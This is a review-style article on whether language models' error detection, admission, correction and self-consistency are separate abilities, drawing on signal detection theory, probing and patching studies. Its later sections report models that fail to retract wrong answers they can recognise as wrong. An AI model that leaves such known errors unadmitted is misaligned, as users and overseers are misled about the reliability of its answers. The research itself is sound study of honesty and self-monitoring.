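# Error detection, error admission, error correction and self-consistency in language models: one ability or several?

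## The abilities in question and how separation is tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its answers are fluent but sometimes wrong. Researchers study whether a model can detect that its answer is wrong, admit the error, correct it, or give the same answer when asked again. Whether a model that does well on one of these also does well on the others is an empirical question, although it is natural to group them all under a heading such as self-knowledge and expect that it would. Answering the question takes careful definitions and a little arithmetic.

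Suppose a user asks a model for 17 times 24, and the model answers 398. The right answer is 408.

*Error detection* means telling one's own wrong answers from one's right ones, whether or not the model says anything about it. Suppose a model has written "17 × 24 = 398". If a researcher later shows it that line and asks whether it is correct, the model may answer no. Its internal state after writing 398 may also differ in some readable way from its state after writing a correct product. Both observations bear on error detection. But a model that calls every product wrong would also answer no here without detecting anything, so its answers about wrong products have to be compared with its answers about right ones.

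*Error admission* means stating that one's own answer or attempt was wrong or failed. If the model writes 398 and immediately adds, unprompted, "that is not right", it has made a *retraction*. A model makes a *failure disclosure* when it reports that its attempt did not pass a check supplied with the task, such as a set of software tests.

*Error correction* means replacing a wrong answer with a right one. If the right answer is 408, changing a wrong answer to 412 does not count, even if the model apologises for its mistake. Unless an experiment states otherwise, the model makes the correction without outside help, such as a hint from the user, a calculator, or a second model that points out the mistake.

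*Self-consistency* is agreement among a model's own answers, and it comes in three kinds: across repeated samples, across rewordings and across roles. Models usually choose each next word partly by chance, so ten samples of the question "What is 24 × 17?" might give 398 six times and 408 four times. Asking instead for the number of pencils in 24 boxes of 17 might also change the answer. Across roles, a model might give 398 as the answerer and reject it as the judge. Self-consistency doesn't measure correctness, since a model that gives 398 in every sample and under every wording, and then approves it as the judge, is perfectly consistent even though the correct answer is 408. When an answer is wrong, detecting the error makes the model less consistent across roles, because the judge contradicts the answerer.

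In principle, almost any combination of these outcomes is possible. A model might reject 398 when acting as a judge but never retract it, or apologise for a correct 408. It might also produce 408 on a second attempt by chance, without detecting the error.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists already had terms for part of this. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a chapter on how people manage their own learning and remembering, splits mental processes into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a working model of the object-level. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level, while in control it flows the other way and changes what the object-level does, by starting, continuing or stopping an action. The chapter compares monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

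Control, like speaking into a telephone handset, gives a system no information about what is at the other end. Nelson and Narens therefore held that a system needs a monitoring component that is logically independent of control, even if the two are not always psychologically independent. They described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no influence over it, such as a time traveller forbidden to affect history, and another mechanism that issues commands but gets no feedback. Their definitions thus allow monitoring and control to exist separately, but do not establish whether any particular person or program is built that way.

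Error detection is a form of retrospective monitoring, which means judging a response already given rather than making a prediction about a future one. Error correction is a form of control, since it changes the object-level's output. Admission involves both monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens used people's reports about their own minds as the main source of data on monitoring, but treated those reports as an imperfect instrument whose distortions had to be measured. A model's admission is similarly imperfect evidence about its monitoring. Admission is also partly control, because it is an act that the model can perform or omit.

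Self-consistency does not fit neatly on either side. Agreement across samples or rewordings is a property of object-level outputs and requires no meta-level. Agreement between the answerer and the judge compares an object-level output with a monitoring judgment.

Monitoring may itself involve several abilities. Nelson and Narens reported that three judgments people make about their memory (how hard an item will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know something they cannot currently recall) do not correlate highly. They inferred that whatever underlies these judgments probably has several dimensions. Similarly, different ways of asking a language model to detect errors could measure different abilities.

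Work on language models uses the umbrella term "metacognition" more loosely than psychologists do. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no consensus on its meaning, and many papers apply it to any reflection on an output followed by a revision. In the older framework, metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and adjusting it in response. *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith's (2026) thesis about people, uses a narrower definition, under which control is metacognitive only when its goal is itself a mental state or process, such as steadier attention, and is ordinary cognitive control when it serves an outside goal. By that standard, fixing 398 because a user wants the right number would not count as metacognition, though it would under the broad view that Liu and colleagues deliberately took.

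### Why raw rates mislead

Suppose a model flags 80% of its wrong answers as wrong. That sounds respectable, but the figure means little until one knows how many right answers the model flags as well. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint stimuli, separates the two components of such a performance. *Sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is how well a judge separates wrong answers from right ones, whatever its leaning towards one verdict. The *criterion*, written c, is that leaning. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, gave the formulas:

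d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the hit rate, which for error detection is the proportion of wrong answers that the judge flags as wrong. F is the false-alarm rate, the proportion of right answers it flags as wrong. The function z converts a proportion into standard-deviation units on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes roughly 1, and 0.16 becomes roughly −1.

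The formulas assume that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong answers give more evidence on average, but some right answers give more than some wrong ones. The judge flags every answer whose evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the averages for wrong and right answers, in standard deviations, is d'. A d' of 0 means that the judge cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages is c. A negative c means that the judge leans towards flagging answers, and a positive c means that it leans towards letting them pass.

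Take two invented judges, each of which examines 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (H) | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right answers flagged (F) | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | −0.55 |

Both judges catch 80% of the errors, so that figure alone doesn't distinguish them. Judge A discriminates well and is slightly reluctant to flag. Judge B discriminates poorly but makes up for it by flagging most of what it sees.

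It is just as easy to mistake a difference in criterion for a difference in ability. The entry on signal detection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a participant with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 to another with rates of 0.98 and 0.50. The first is correct 84% of the time and the second 74%, but their sensitivity (d') is about 2 in both cases and only the criterion differs.

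*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 20 language models 524 items each and had them choose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers across five sets of tasks, although Cacioli scored its answers on four of those sets as 100% correct. Counting only withdrawals would make it look like the most self-critical model in the group.

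To guard against such cases, Cacioli used the "withdraw delta", the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right ones (H − F). This is clearly better than H alone, but Stanislaw and Todorov list H − F among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias. The encyclopedia's two participants would have deltas of 0.68 and 0.48 even though their sensitivity is equal.

Five of the 20 models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong, and Cacioli described this behaviour as consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring at all, or with fair monitoring and a very high threshold for withdrawing answers. A model that withdrew 5% of its wrong answers and 0.1% of its right ones would have a d' of about 1.4, but its delta would be 4.9 percentage points, well short of the 15 that Cacioli required to call a model selectively sensitive. The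 classifications also rest on a single run per model, and moving the cut-offs by five points reclassified nine or ten of the 20.

The d' measure is unaffected by response bias only if the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread, for both wrong and right answers. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that graded ratings can test these assumptions but yes-or-no verdicts cannot. A rate of exactly 0 or 1, which is common in small experiments and with extreme criteria, has no finite z-score. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each type, before computing the rates.

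Sensitivity also differs from calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual chance of being right. A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of them right is well calibrated overall, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Some of what looks like good self-monitoring may also reflect only how well a model does the task. Liu and colleagues describe a refined measure of sensitivity, meta-d', which researchers divide by a measure of task performance to correct for this.

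### Admission as a chain

Before a model admits an error through detection, it has to check the answer, the check has to catch the error, and the model has to report what the check caught. For a wrong answer, and leaving aside admissions with no detection behind them, this gives a product of conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar reads "given":

P(admit) = P(check) × P(detect | check) × P(admit | detect)

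A model may admit few of its errors because it rarely checks its answers, because it misses errors when it checks, or because it doesn't report the errors it finds. Suppose one model checks 10% of its wrong answers, catches 90% of the errors it checks, and reports 90% of those it catches. A second checks 90%, catches 10% and reports 90%. A third checks 90%, catches 90% and reports 10%. All three admit 8.1% of their errors, so that figure alone does not show whether the remedy is a reminder to check, better knowledge of the subject, or a change in how readily the model reports errors.

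Experimenters can separate the links by holding one of them fixed. Asking a model outright whether 398 is correct more or less forces a check, so its verdicts mainly test the detection link, provided experimenters also collect its verdicts on right answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) used this approach. It had a model answer a question and then continue writing, to see whether it would retract the answer, and included only examples in which the model could recognise its wrong answer as wrong when asked separately. Simple ignorance therefore cannot explain a missing retraction. The model may not have checked its answer while writing, may have failed to detect the error at that moment although it succeeds when asked, or may have registered the error and carried on regardless.

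Error correction can follow its own chain, which shares the checking and detection steps with admission but ends with P(repair | detect) instead of P(admit | detect). Repair can be the hard step. For example, 398 cannot be a multiple of 24 because it is not divisible by 3, which shows that the answer is wrong but does not give the correct answer, 408. We have reason to expect admission and correction to rise and fall together because they share steps, but also to vary separately because their last steps differ. Experiments have to determine which effect is stronger.

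### Single and double dissociations

The experiments look for *dissociations*, which are findings that one performance is impaired or changed while another is not. For example, a model might detect its errors at the usual rate but correct hardly any. A *double dissociation* adds another case in which the second performance is impaired or changed while the first is not.

The terms "dissociation" and "double dissociation" come from the study of brain injury. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the second to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced it in 1955 because a one-way dissociation can occur without two separate abilities. Two tasks may draw on the same component, and damage to it may impair only the harder task. Likewise, if correcting an error is just harder than detecting it, a weak model will show detection without correction even though both depend on a single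 ability. That explanation becomes much less plausible if a second model shows correction without detection.

A reverse case is most clearly informative when theory has ruled it out. Davies gives an example from memory research in the 1960s, when the dominant view was that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient HM, who had intact short-term memory but could not store new events for the long term, fitted that view well. Another patient, KF, had badly impaired short-term memory but normal long-term learning, and opinion shifted towards a second route into long-term memory. The idea that correction always depends on detection can be tested in the same way. If it is true, no model should be able to correct errors that it cannot detect, so a reliable case of a model doing this would mean that correction can happen without detection.

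Under a loose definition of dissociation, a patient could qualify by scoring just inside the normal range on one task and just outside it on the other. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, in *Wanted* (2003), therefore also required a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores. A stricter form of double dissociation requires a crossover, in which model X beats model Y at detection and Y beats X at correction. Even a crossover supports separate abilities only as the best explanation of the results, not as a proven conclusion, and critics have offered rival explanations.

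### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers look for dissociations in language models in four ways. The most direct is to compare different models on the same tasks, as one compares patients. Cacioli did this with 20 models, though for abilities slightly different from the four defined above. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest withdraw delta, at 39.4 points, but when it could ask for a hint before answering, it answered directly on 98.6% of items. Gemma 27B had a delta of only 10.9 points and answered directly on 36.1% of items. This looks like a crossover between judging answers afterwards and regulating effort beforehand.

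Task difficulty may explain much of this result. The scoring gave full credit for a correct direct answer and half credit for a correct answer with a hint, so a model does best to answer directly whenever it has a better than even chance of being right, as a strong model usually will. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.57, which is too wide to establish independence. Comparing models is also a problem because neuropsychologists assume that their patients shared one mental architecture before injury, and models from different companies may never have shared one.

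Changing the prompt avoids that problem because it does not change the model. If an instruction to double-check raises admission while detection stays the same, the cause cannot be a difference between two models. However, a new prompt rarely changes only one thing. An instruction to look for mistakes may improve the model's search and may also lower its threshold for reporting a mistake, so d' and c matter as much here as in comparisons between models.

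Other experiments study the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text and uses to produce its next word. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations, such as whether the answer just written is right. A successful probe shows that the information is present in readable form, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene. In *steering*, they add a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations while the model writes, for instance to push it towards the state that usually accompanies false statements, and observe how the output changes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* used steering to make retractions more or less frequent. In *activation patching*, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into the same place in another. If the second run's output changes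 to match the first's, that place helps cause the behaviour. These interventions are the nearest equivalent to a controlled lesion, with the advantage that researchers can undo them.

Training makes a more lasting change to the model by adjusting its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes its activations. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue training a model on examples of the responses they want, which makes similar responses more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own responses, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more frequent. Researchers can use either method to target one performance, such as admission, and then measure whether the others change. If only the trained performance changes, the result is a dissociation within a single model's training history. If several change together, they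 may depend on a shared step, or the training examples may have taught more than one of them.

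## How a model registers that its own answer is wrong

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 55% and Canberra 40%, so it wrongly answers Sydney. If its confidence in that answer is just the 55%, checking can't help, because Sydney will still be the most probable answer. Yet models do notice some of their errors, so the check presumably uses information that the model didn't use to choose its answer.

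### First-order and second-order confidence

People also often notice a slip moments after making it, before anyone points it out. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three mathematical models of how this could happen. In all three, an observer makes a simple choice, such as whether dots on a screen are moving left (−1) or right (+1). The observer receives a noisy sample of evidence, X_act, centred on the true value, and answers "right" if it is above zero and "left" if below. Confidence is the probability that the answer is correct, given a quantity called X_conf. The models differ in where X_conf comes from.

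In the *first-order* model, X_conf is simply X_act, so the same evidence produces both the choice and the confidence. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally likely, then:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X_act|))

A sample of +0.3 produces the answer "right" with about 65% confidence. Weaker evidence moves confidence closer to 50% but never below it, because evidence that favoured "left" would have produced the answer "left". This observer can therefore be unsure of its answer but can never conclude that it was probably wrong.

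The *postdecisional* model adds evidence that arrives after the choice, so that X_conf = X_act + X_new. If the observer answers "right" on a sample of +0.3 and then receives another of −1.0, the total is −0.7 and confidence in "right" falls to about 20%, which gives the observer good reason to report an error.

In the *second-order* model, X_conf is a separate sample that is only partly correlated with X_act. The observer uses X_conf to judge its own choice much as it would judge another person's, and treats the choice itself as further evidence. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence was about 70% even when X_conf favored neither option, because the process that made the choice was usually reliable. Errors are easiest to detect when X_conf is precise and not too strongly correlated with X_act. If the two samples are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the model reduces to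 the first-order one and can no longer detect errors.

The postdecisional and second-order models both allow error detection, so ruling out the first-order model does not show which of the two is right. One test is whether making a choice affects confidence in it, as only the second-order model predicts. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, who asked people whether a word solved an anagram. Confidence ratings given after the decision distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than ratings given before it.

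### A signal at the end of the answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) applied this framework to language models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. In their version, X_act corresponds to the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. They argue that a purely first-order model could never detect its own errors, because the chosen answer has the highest probability by definition.

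That argument is too strong for open-ended questions. The 50% floor on first-order confidence exists because the observer has only two options. A trivia question has thousands of possible answers, and the most probable one might have a probability of only 20%. A first-order system could then correctly report that its answer was probably wrong, though it still couldn't prefer a different one. Whether language models have a separate check is therefore an empirical question.

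Kumaran and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 7,227 factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model first gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, it then received the question with its own answer and replied "Y" or "N" to indicate whether the answer was correct. Finally, it received all of this again and answered the question again. The model always chose the most probable next token, so a different second answer could not result from random sampling. Because the model was prompted for a verdict, the experiment tests detection and not unprompted retraction.

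Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly at the first attempt. It confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues, who counted a confirmed right answer as a hit, report a d' of 1.67 and a c of −1.34. Counting a flagged error as the hit instead leaves d' unchanged and makes c +1.34, a strong bias towards letting answers pass. The rounded percentages give slightly different values, 1.59 and 1.26, because z changes steeply for proportions near 0 or 1. The reported values correspond to confirming about 98.5% of right answers and 69.3% of wrong ones, which is consistent with the 30.8% of errors listed as flagged in an appendix.

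Gemma therefore misses most of its errors even though its sensitivity is fairly good. With the same d' and a neutral threshold, it would flag about 80% of its errors but also about 20% of its right answers, more than 1,000 in all. At its actual threshold, it flagged 540 wrong answers and only about 100 right ones. A high threshold can be reasonable for a model that is usually right.

Results from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, show how much the threshold matters. On 3,500 of the questions, its d' was 1.63, almost the same as Gemma's, but it flagged 49.6% of its errors because its threshold (the criterion) was lower, at 0.83.

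Gemma's threshold also varied with the answers it judged. On 1,929 of the questions, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its answer with a wrong one written by another model and labelled it "The candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 59% of its own errors on these questions, 31% of plausible substitutes, and 2% of answers from an unrelated subject. Its d' rose from 1.78 for its own answers to 2.57 for plausible substitutes and 5.08 for unrelated ones. The label and the answer changed together, so these results don't establish that Gemma favours its own work. Most of the substitutes, unlike Gemma's own errors, were also on questions it had answered correctly, where a wrong answer is easier to reject.

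The behavioural evidence against a first-order account comes from comparing token probabilities with stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured how well each predicts the model's later verdict on its answer. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen confirmed answer scores higher than a randomly chosen flagged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Token probabilities alone gave 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers only, token probabilities did no better than guessing (0.48), while stated confidence still gave 0.74. The verdict and the stated confidence therefore share some information that the token probabilities lack. But stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally good at predicting whether the first answer was actually right (0.74 and 0.76).

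Kumaran and colleagues then looked for the shared information inside the model. The model's activations at each position in a text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so those at the line break just after the answer can reflect the question and the complete answer, but not the request for a verdict that follows. A probe trained on the line-break activations predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers alone, the probe's AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of token probabilities and stated confidence. Gemma had apparently computed most of its verdict before it processed the request for one.

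This probe learned to predict the model's verdict, not whether the answer was right. Its scores correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with actual correctness. The result shows that the verdict exists early, but not that Gemma internally detects errors that it then approves.

### Whether the signal does anything

Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the verdict depends on the line break. They replaced the tokens of the answer with averages from other questions, so that the model no longer had access to its answer. On 1,000 questions, this reduced d' from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer (a successive stage of computation at each position) at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 30 of Gemma's 62 raised d' to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the last token of the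 answer at layer 15, or the last token of the prompt at layer 35, recovered the whole loss. This suggests that information moves from the answer through the line break to the position where the model produces its verdict.

The line break could have this effect because it holds a judgment of the answer, or because it holds enough of the answer for later layers to compute that judgment. Patching can't distinguish these possibilities, but the probe's accuracy favours the first.

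The reverse experiment replaced activations in an otherwise intact run with an average. Doing this at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, but doing it at the last token of the answer eliminated error detection throughout the early and middle layers. At layer 27, where error detection was beginning to recover, d' was 0.82 when only the answer token was overwritten and 0.31 when the line break was overwritten as well. The line break is thus sufficient to restore much of the model's error detection but not necessary for it, because the answer token carries the same information.

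Qwen showed the same pattern, except that hiding its answer reduced d' only from 1.44 to 0.83, so it kept more than half of its sensitivity. Kumaran and colleagues think the question alone probably carried information about difficulty. If so, much of Qwen's apparent error detection is recognition that a question is of a kind it often gets wrong. Gemma lost nearly all of its sensitivity in the same test, which suggests that it does respond to the particular answer.

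Kumaran and colleagues compared only first-order and second-order accounts, and concluded that language models have a second-order architecture. Their results count against confidence being a readout of token probabilities, but a postdecisional process, in which further computation on the finished answer adds to the original evidence, would also explain them. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, concluded that people's confidence and error monitoring both rely on processing after the decision, within the systems that made it. A more direct test for language models would follow the anagram experiment and compare confidence in an answer before and after the model commits to it.

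### Noticing an error and being able to fix it

In the third step of the experiment, Gemma answered again, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The results bear directly on whether detection and correction are one ability. Gemma's verdict on its first answer had a large effect on whether it changed that answer. It revised 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed. The verdict had much less effect on whether a revision worked. Gemma changed 528 wrong answers it had flagged and 328 it had endorsed, and about a third of each group became right (29% to 34%).

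About a third of flagged errors ended up corrected, compared with roughly 9% of errors the model had endorsed as correct. This is almost entirely because the model was more likely to try again after flagging an error, and flagging did little to make the attempt succeed. Qwen behaved similarly, with revisions succeeding 25.7% of the time after a flag and 35.4% after an endorsement.

Kumaran and colleagues also could not tell from Gemma's outward behaviour which revisions would succeed. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, stated confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.524 and the strength of the verdict with 0.531, both close to guessing. Combining the behavioural measures did no better, at 0.475. The probe at the line break reached 0.614, meaning it would rank a successful revision above a failed one about 61% of the time.

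Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix its error. The effect is modest, however, and little of it seems to come from a specifically internal signal. A control classifier that they trained only on the words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted whether the second answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.585, though possibly on a different set of answers.

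Results were stronger in other settings but are harder to interpret. With the substituted answers, the probe predicted successful revision with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly, so the probe may just have detected which questions the model could already answer. The AUROC was also 0.86 on MNLI, a task in which the model labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kumaran and colleagues restricted that analysis to pairs in the "neither" category because Gemma endorsed nearly all its answers in the other two. With only three labels, a model that rejects one would often find the correct label by guessing between the other two.

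The MNLI experiment also hints that detection and correction depend on partly different information inside the model. A probe trained to predict verdicts on MNLI worked well on the trivia questions (0.934), but a probe trained on the trivia questions worked poorly on MNLI (0.587). Probes trained to predict successful revisions did not transfer in either direction. Some of the information behind a verdict may therefore be common to both tasks, while the information behind a successful revision seems specific to each.

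Gemma changed 328 wrong answers that it had endorsed, and it corrected about a third of them without having flagged them. These corrections look like the rarer half of a double dissociation, correction without detection, but an endorsement doesn't rule out detection. The model's threshold for flagging was high, and the probe could predict which endorsed errors Gemma would change (AUROC 0.867), so some evidence of error may have been present below the threshold.

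Gemma had to give its first answer without reasoning, but its second answers often included reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working through the question at greater length rather than from an internal error signal.

### Checks that look only for agreement

Work on arithmetic suggests a much shallower kind of checking. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, could judge if worked solutions to addition problems were valid. In some faulty solutions, the calculation and the final answer did not match, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In others, the final answer repeated the error: "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." A model scored a point only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted a correct version of it.

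Average accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99% on mismatches, but only from 3% to 41% on consistent errors. Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, which was trained for mathematics, had the highest score on mismatches and the lowest on consistent errors. All four models gave the correct sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves, so they could add 5 and 8 but did not use the result to check "5 + 8 = 16".

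Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the checking to a small number of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. These "consistency heads" respond to whether the digits in the equation match those in the final answer. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the researchers copied the activity of six such heads from a problem where the digits differed into one where the same wrong digits appeared in both places. Amplified to about three times its original strength, the copied activity made the model much better at rejecting the error. As a control, they copied the activity of six other heads chosen at random.

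Timing may explain why the models did not use the correct sum. They compare digits in the middle layers, but the correct sum becomes readable mainly in the later layers, after the check is over. To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues took activations from layer 22 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and added them at layer 1, where the check could use them. Accuracy on consistent errors improved by around 81%, and three of the four models showed significant gains from the same kind of intervention. The explanation also fits Phi-3 Mini, which did best on consistent errors before the intervention and was the only model in which a probe could read the correct sum with much success in the middle layers.

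These were planted errors in sums of single digits, and the models were small even by 2025 standards. A consistency head can't explain Gemma's verdicts on trivia, where the answer appears only once, so there is no second copy to compare it with. Both accounts may be right, each for a different task. The blind spot still matters for a model's own work, because a model that miscalculates a sum will usually carry the wrong number forward, and so its errors will tend to be the consistent kind.

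### Readable information that a model does not use

A model can represent the correct answer internally and still write a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit addition problems and examined its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit the model was about to write and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum. Both were more than 90% accurate in the later layers. When the two predictions differ, the model is probably about to make an error. Detectors built on this idea, or trained directly to predict correctness, were mostly more than 90% accurate on a set in which half the answers were wrong.

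A probe that finds the correct sum might have done the addition itself, from the two numbers in the question. To test this, Sun and colleagues probed different layers and found that their probes could read the two numbers at layer 5, but could read the correct sum accurately only in much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were available. Sun and colleagues still interpreted the result cautiously, suggesting that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the sum that the model fails to decode fully.

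The detectors also worked on word problems that require only addition, where they identified wrong steps with over 80% accuracy. When Sun and colleagues used them to choose which steps the model should redo, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps without making any correct step wrong. The model had outside help with these corrections, because the researchers and their detectors found the errors. The detectors also predict errors rather than judge finished answers, because they take their readings before the answer exists.

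The same gap between internal information and output appears with factual questions. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), which Kumaran and colleagues describe, Orgad and colleagues trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. The signal was concentrated at the answer tokens. They also sorted errors by how consistently a model repeated them across samples, and found that activations predicted the type of error. In some cases a model encoded the correct answer while consistently giving a wrong one. This is stronger evidence of unexpressed knowledge than a probe that predicts the model's own verdict, because these probes were trained on whether the answers were correct.

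A model may not use the information a probe can read, so such findings do not by themselves show that the model "knows" it is wrong. For example, Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could read Gemma's coming verdict at positions just after the line break, but restoring the activations there did not bring back any error detection. In *Confidence is Not Competence* (Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), the readable information was a model's internal estimate of whether it could solve a problem.

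A simple probe recovered models' beliefs about whether their own answers were correct, across several model families and on mathematics, code, planning and logic problems. But Sanyal and colleagues challenged the assumption that if researchers can read such a belief, they can also use it to control what the model does.

### Confidence in use

Behavioural tests measure whether a model acts on its confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, wanted a test that did not depend on models' self-reports, because a model can produce a convincing report of uncertainty by imitating the many descriptions of people's thoughts in its training text. Liu and colleagues likewise treat it as unsettled whether, and to what extent, language models genuinely exhibit metacognitive behaviour or mimic it. Ackerman based the test on experiments with animals, which can show uncertainty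 by declining a difficult trial.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. To maximise the team's score, the model should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's earlier performance on the same questions. He also controlled for signs of difficulty that anyone could see, such as the question's topic and length, because a model could delegate every long chemistry question without using its own confidence.

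Many of the 17 models delegated more often on questions they had previously got wrong, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation, which measures the relationship that remains after these controls, was 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Past correctness is a rough measure of confidence, so Ackerman also used the spread of probabilities across the answer options where possible. The best model reached nearly 0.5 on that measure. Newer models generally did better.

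A model that scores low in this game may still have a confidence signal. Some models were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and Ackerman suggests that this may explain why GPT-5 (run without extended reasoning) did poorly. Their reluctance is again a matter of threshold, which training after the initial learning from text may have set. The game also measures confidence before the model answers, so it provides only indirect evidence of whether a model can detect an error in an answer it has already given.

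Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is shown a question it has answered before and told that its answer, which it cannot see, was incorrect. To choose a different answer, it has to work out what it would have said. Any change of wording can alter a model's answer, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told only that its response had been "lost in transmission". Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, though the effect was modest and some appeared to use strategies that did not require self-knowledge. The models that did well were not the ones that did well at delegating. Ackerman infers that predicting one's own output is a separate skill from assessing one's confidence, and a rarer one.

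A model's confidence can also fail to match its accuracy. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared models whose abilities had been reduced in different ways, such as by shrinking the model, degrading part of its memory, or cutting its reasoning short. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration. They were much more overconfident when their knowledge was partial or outdated than when they had no relevant knowledge or answered from evidence supplied with the question. This suggests that a model is especially likely to state an error with confidence when it partly remembers a fact, though an overconfident model might still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

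## Errors a model can recognise but does not admit

A model asked to name a politician who was born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton" without correcting itself, yet correctly give her birthplace as Chicago in a separate conversation. Yang and Jia studied many such cases in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* and disagreed with the natural conclusion that these are clear cases of detection without admission, in which the model knew its answer was wrong but did not say so.

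### Wrong answers that the model itself contradicts

Yang and Jia tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B, on two kinds of question that models often get wrong. The Wikidata questions ask for a person with a given profession and birthplace. The Celebrity questions name a famous person's parent and ask for the child. This is harder for models than naming the parent; for example, they can name Tom Cruise's mother more easily than Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

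The researchers sampled answers from a model, then asked it verification questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, and a right answer only if the model got every verification question right. They then showed the model the original question and the answer, as if it had just written the answer itself, and let it continue.

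A larger Llama model judged whether each continuation took the answer back, and it agreed with human judgments on 77 of 80 examples. The standard for a retraction was generous. One sample reply in the model's instructions names Guus Hiddink as a football manager born in Sydney and then gives his birthplace as Melbourne, which counts as a retraction even though the reply never calls the answer wrong.

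Even so, retractions were rare. In the table, recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted, and precision is the share of its retractions that concerned wrong answers.

| Model | Wikidata recall | Wikidata precision | Celebrity recall | Celebrity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 0.90 | 15% | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 0.88 | 3% | 0.97 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13% | 0.99 | 1.5% | 0.88 |

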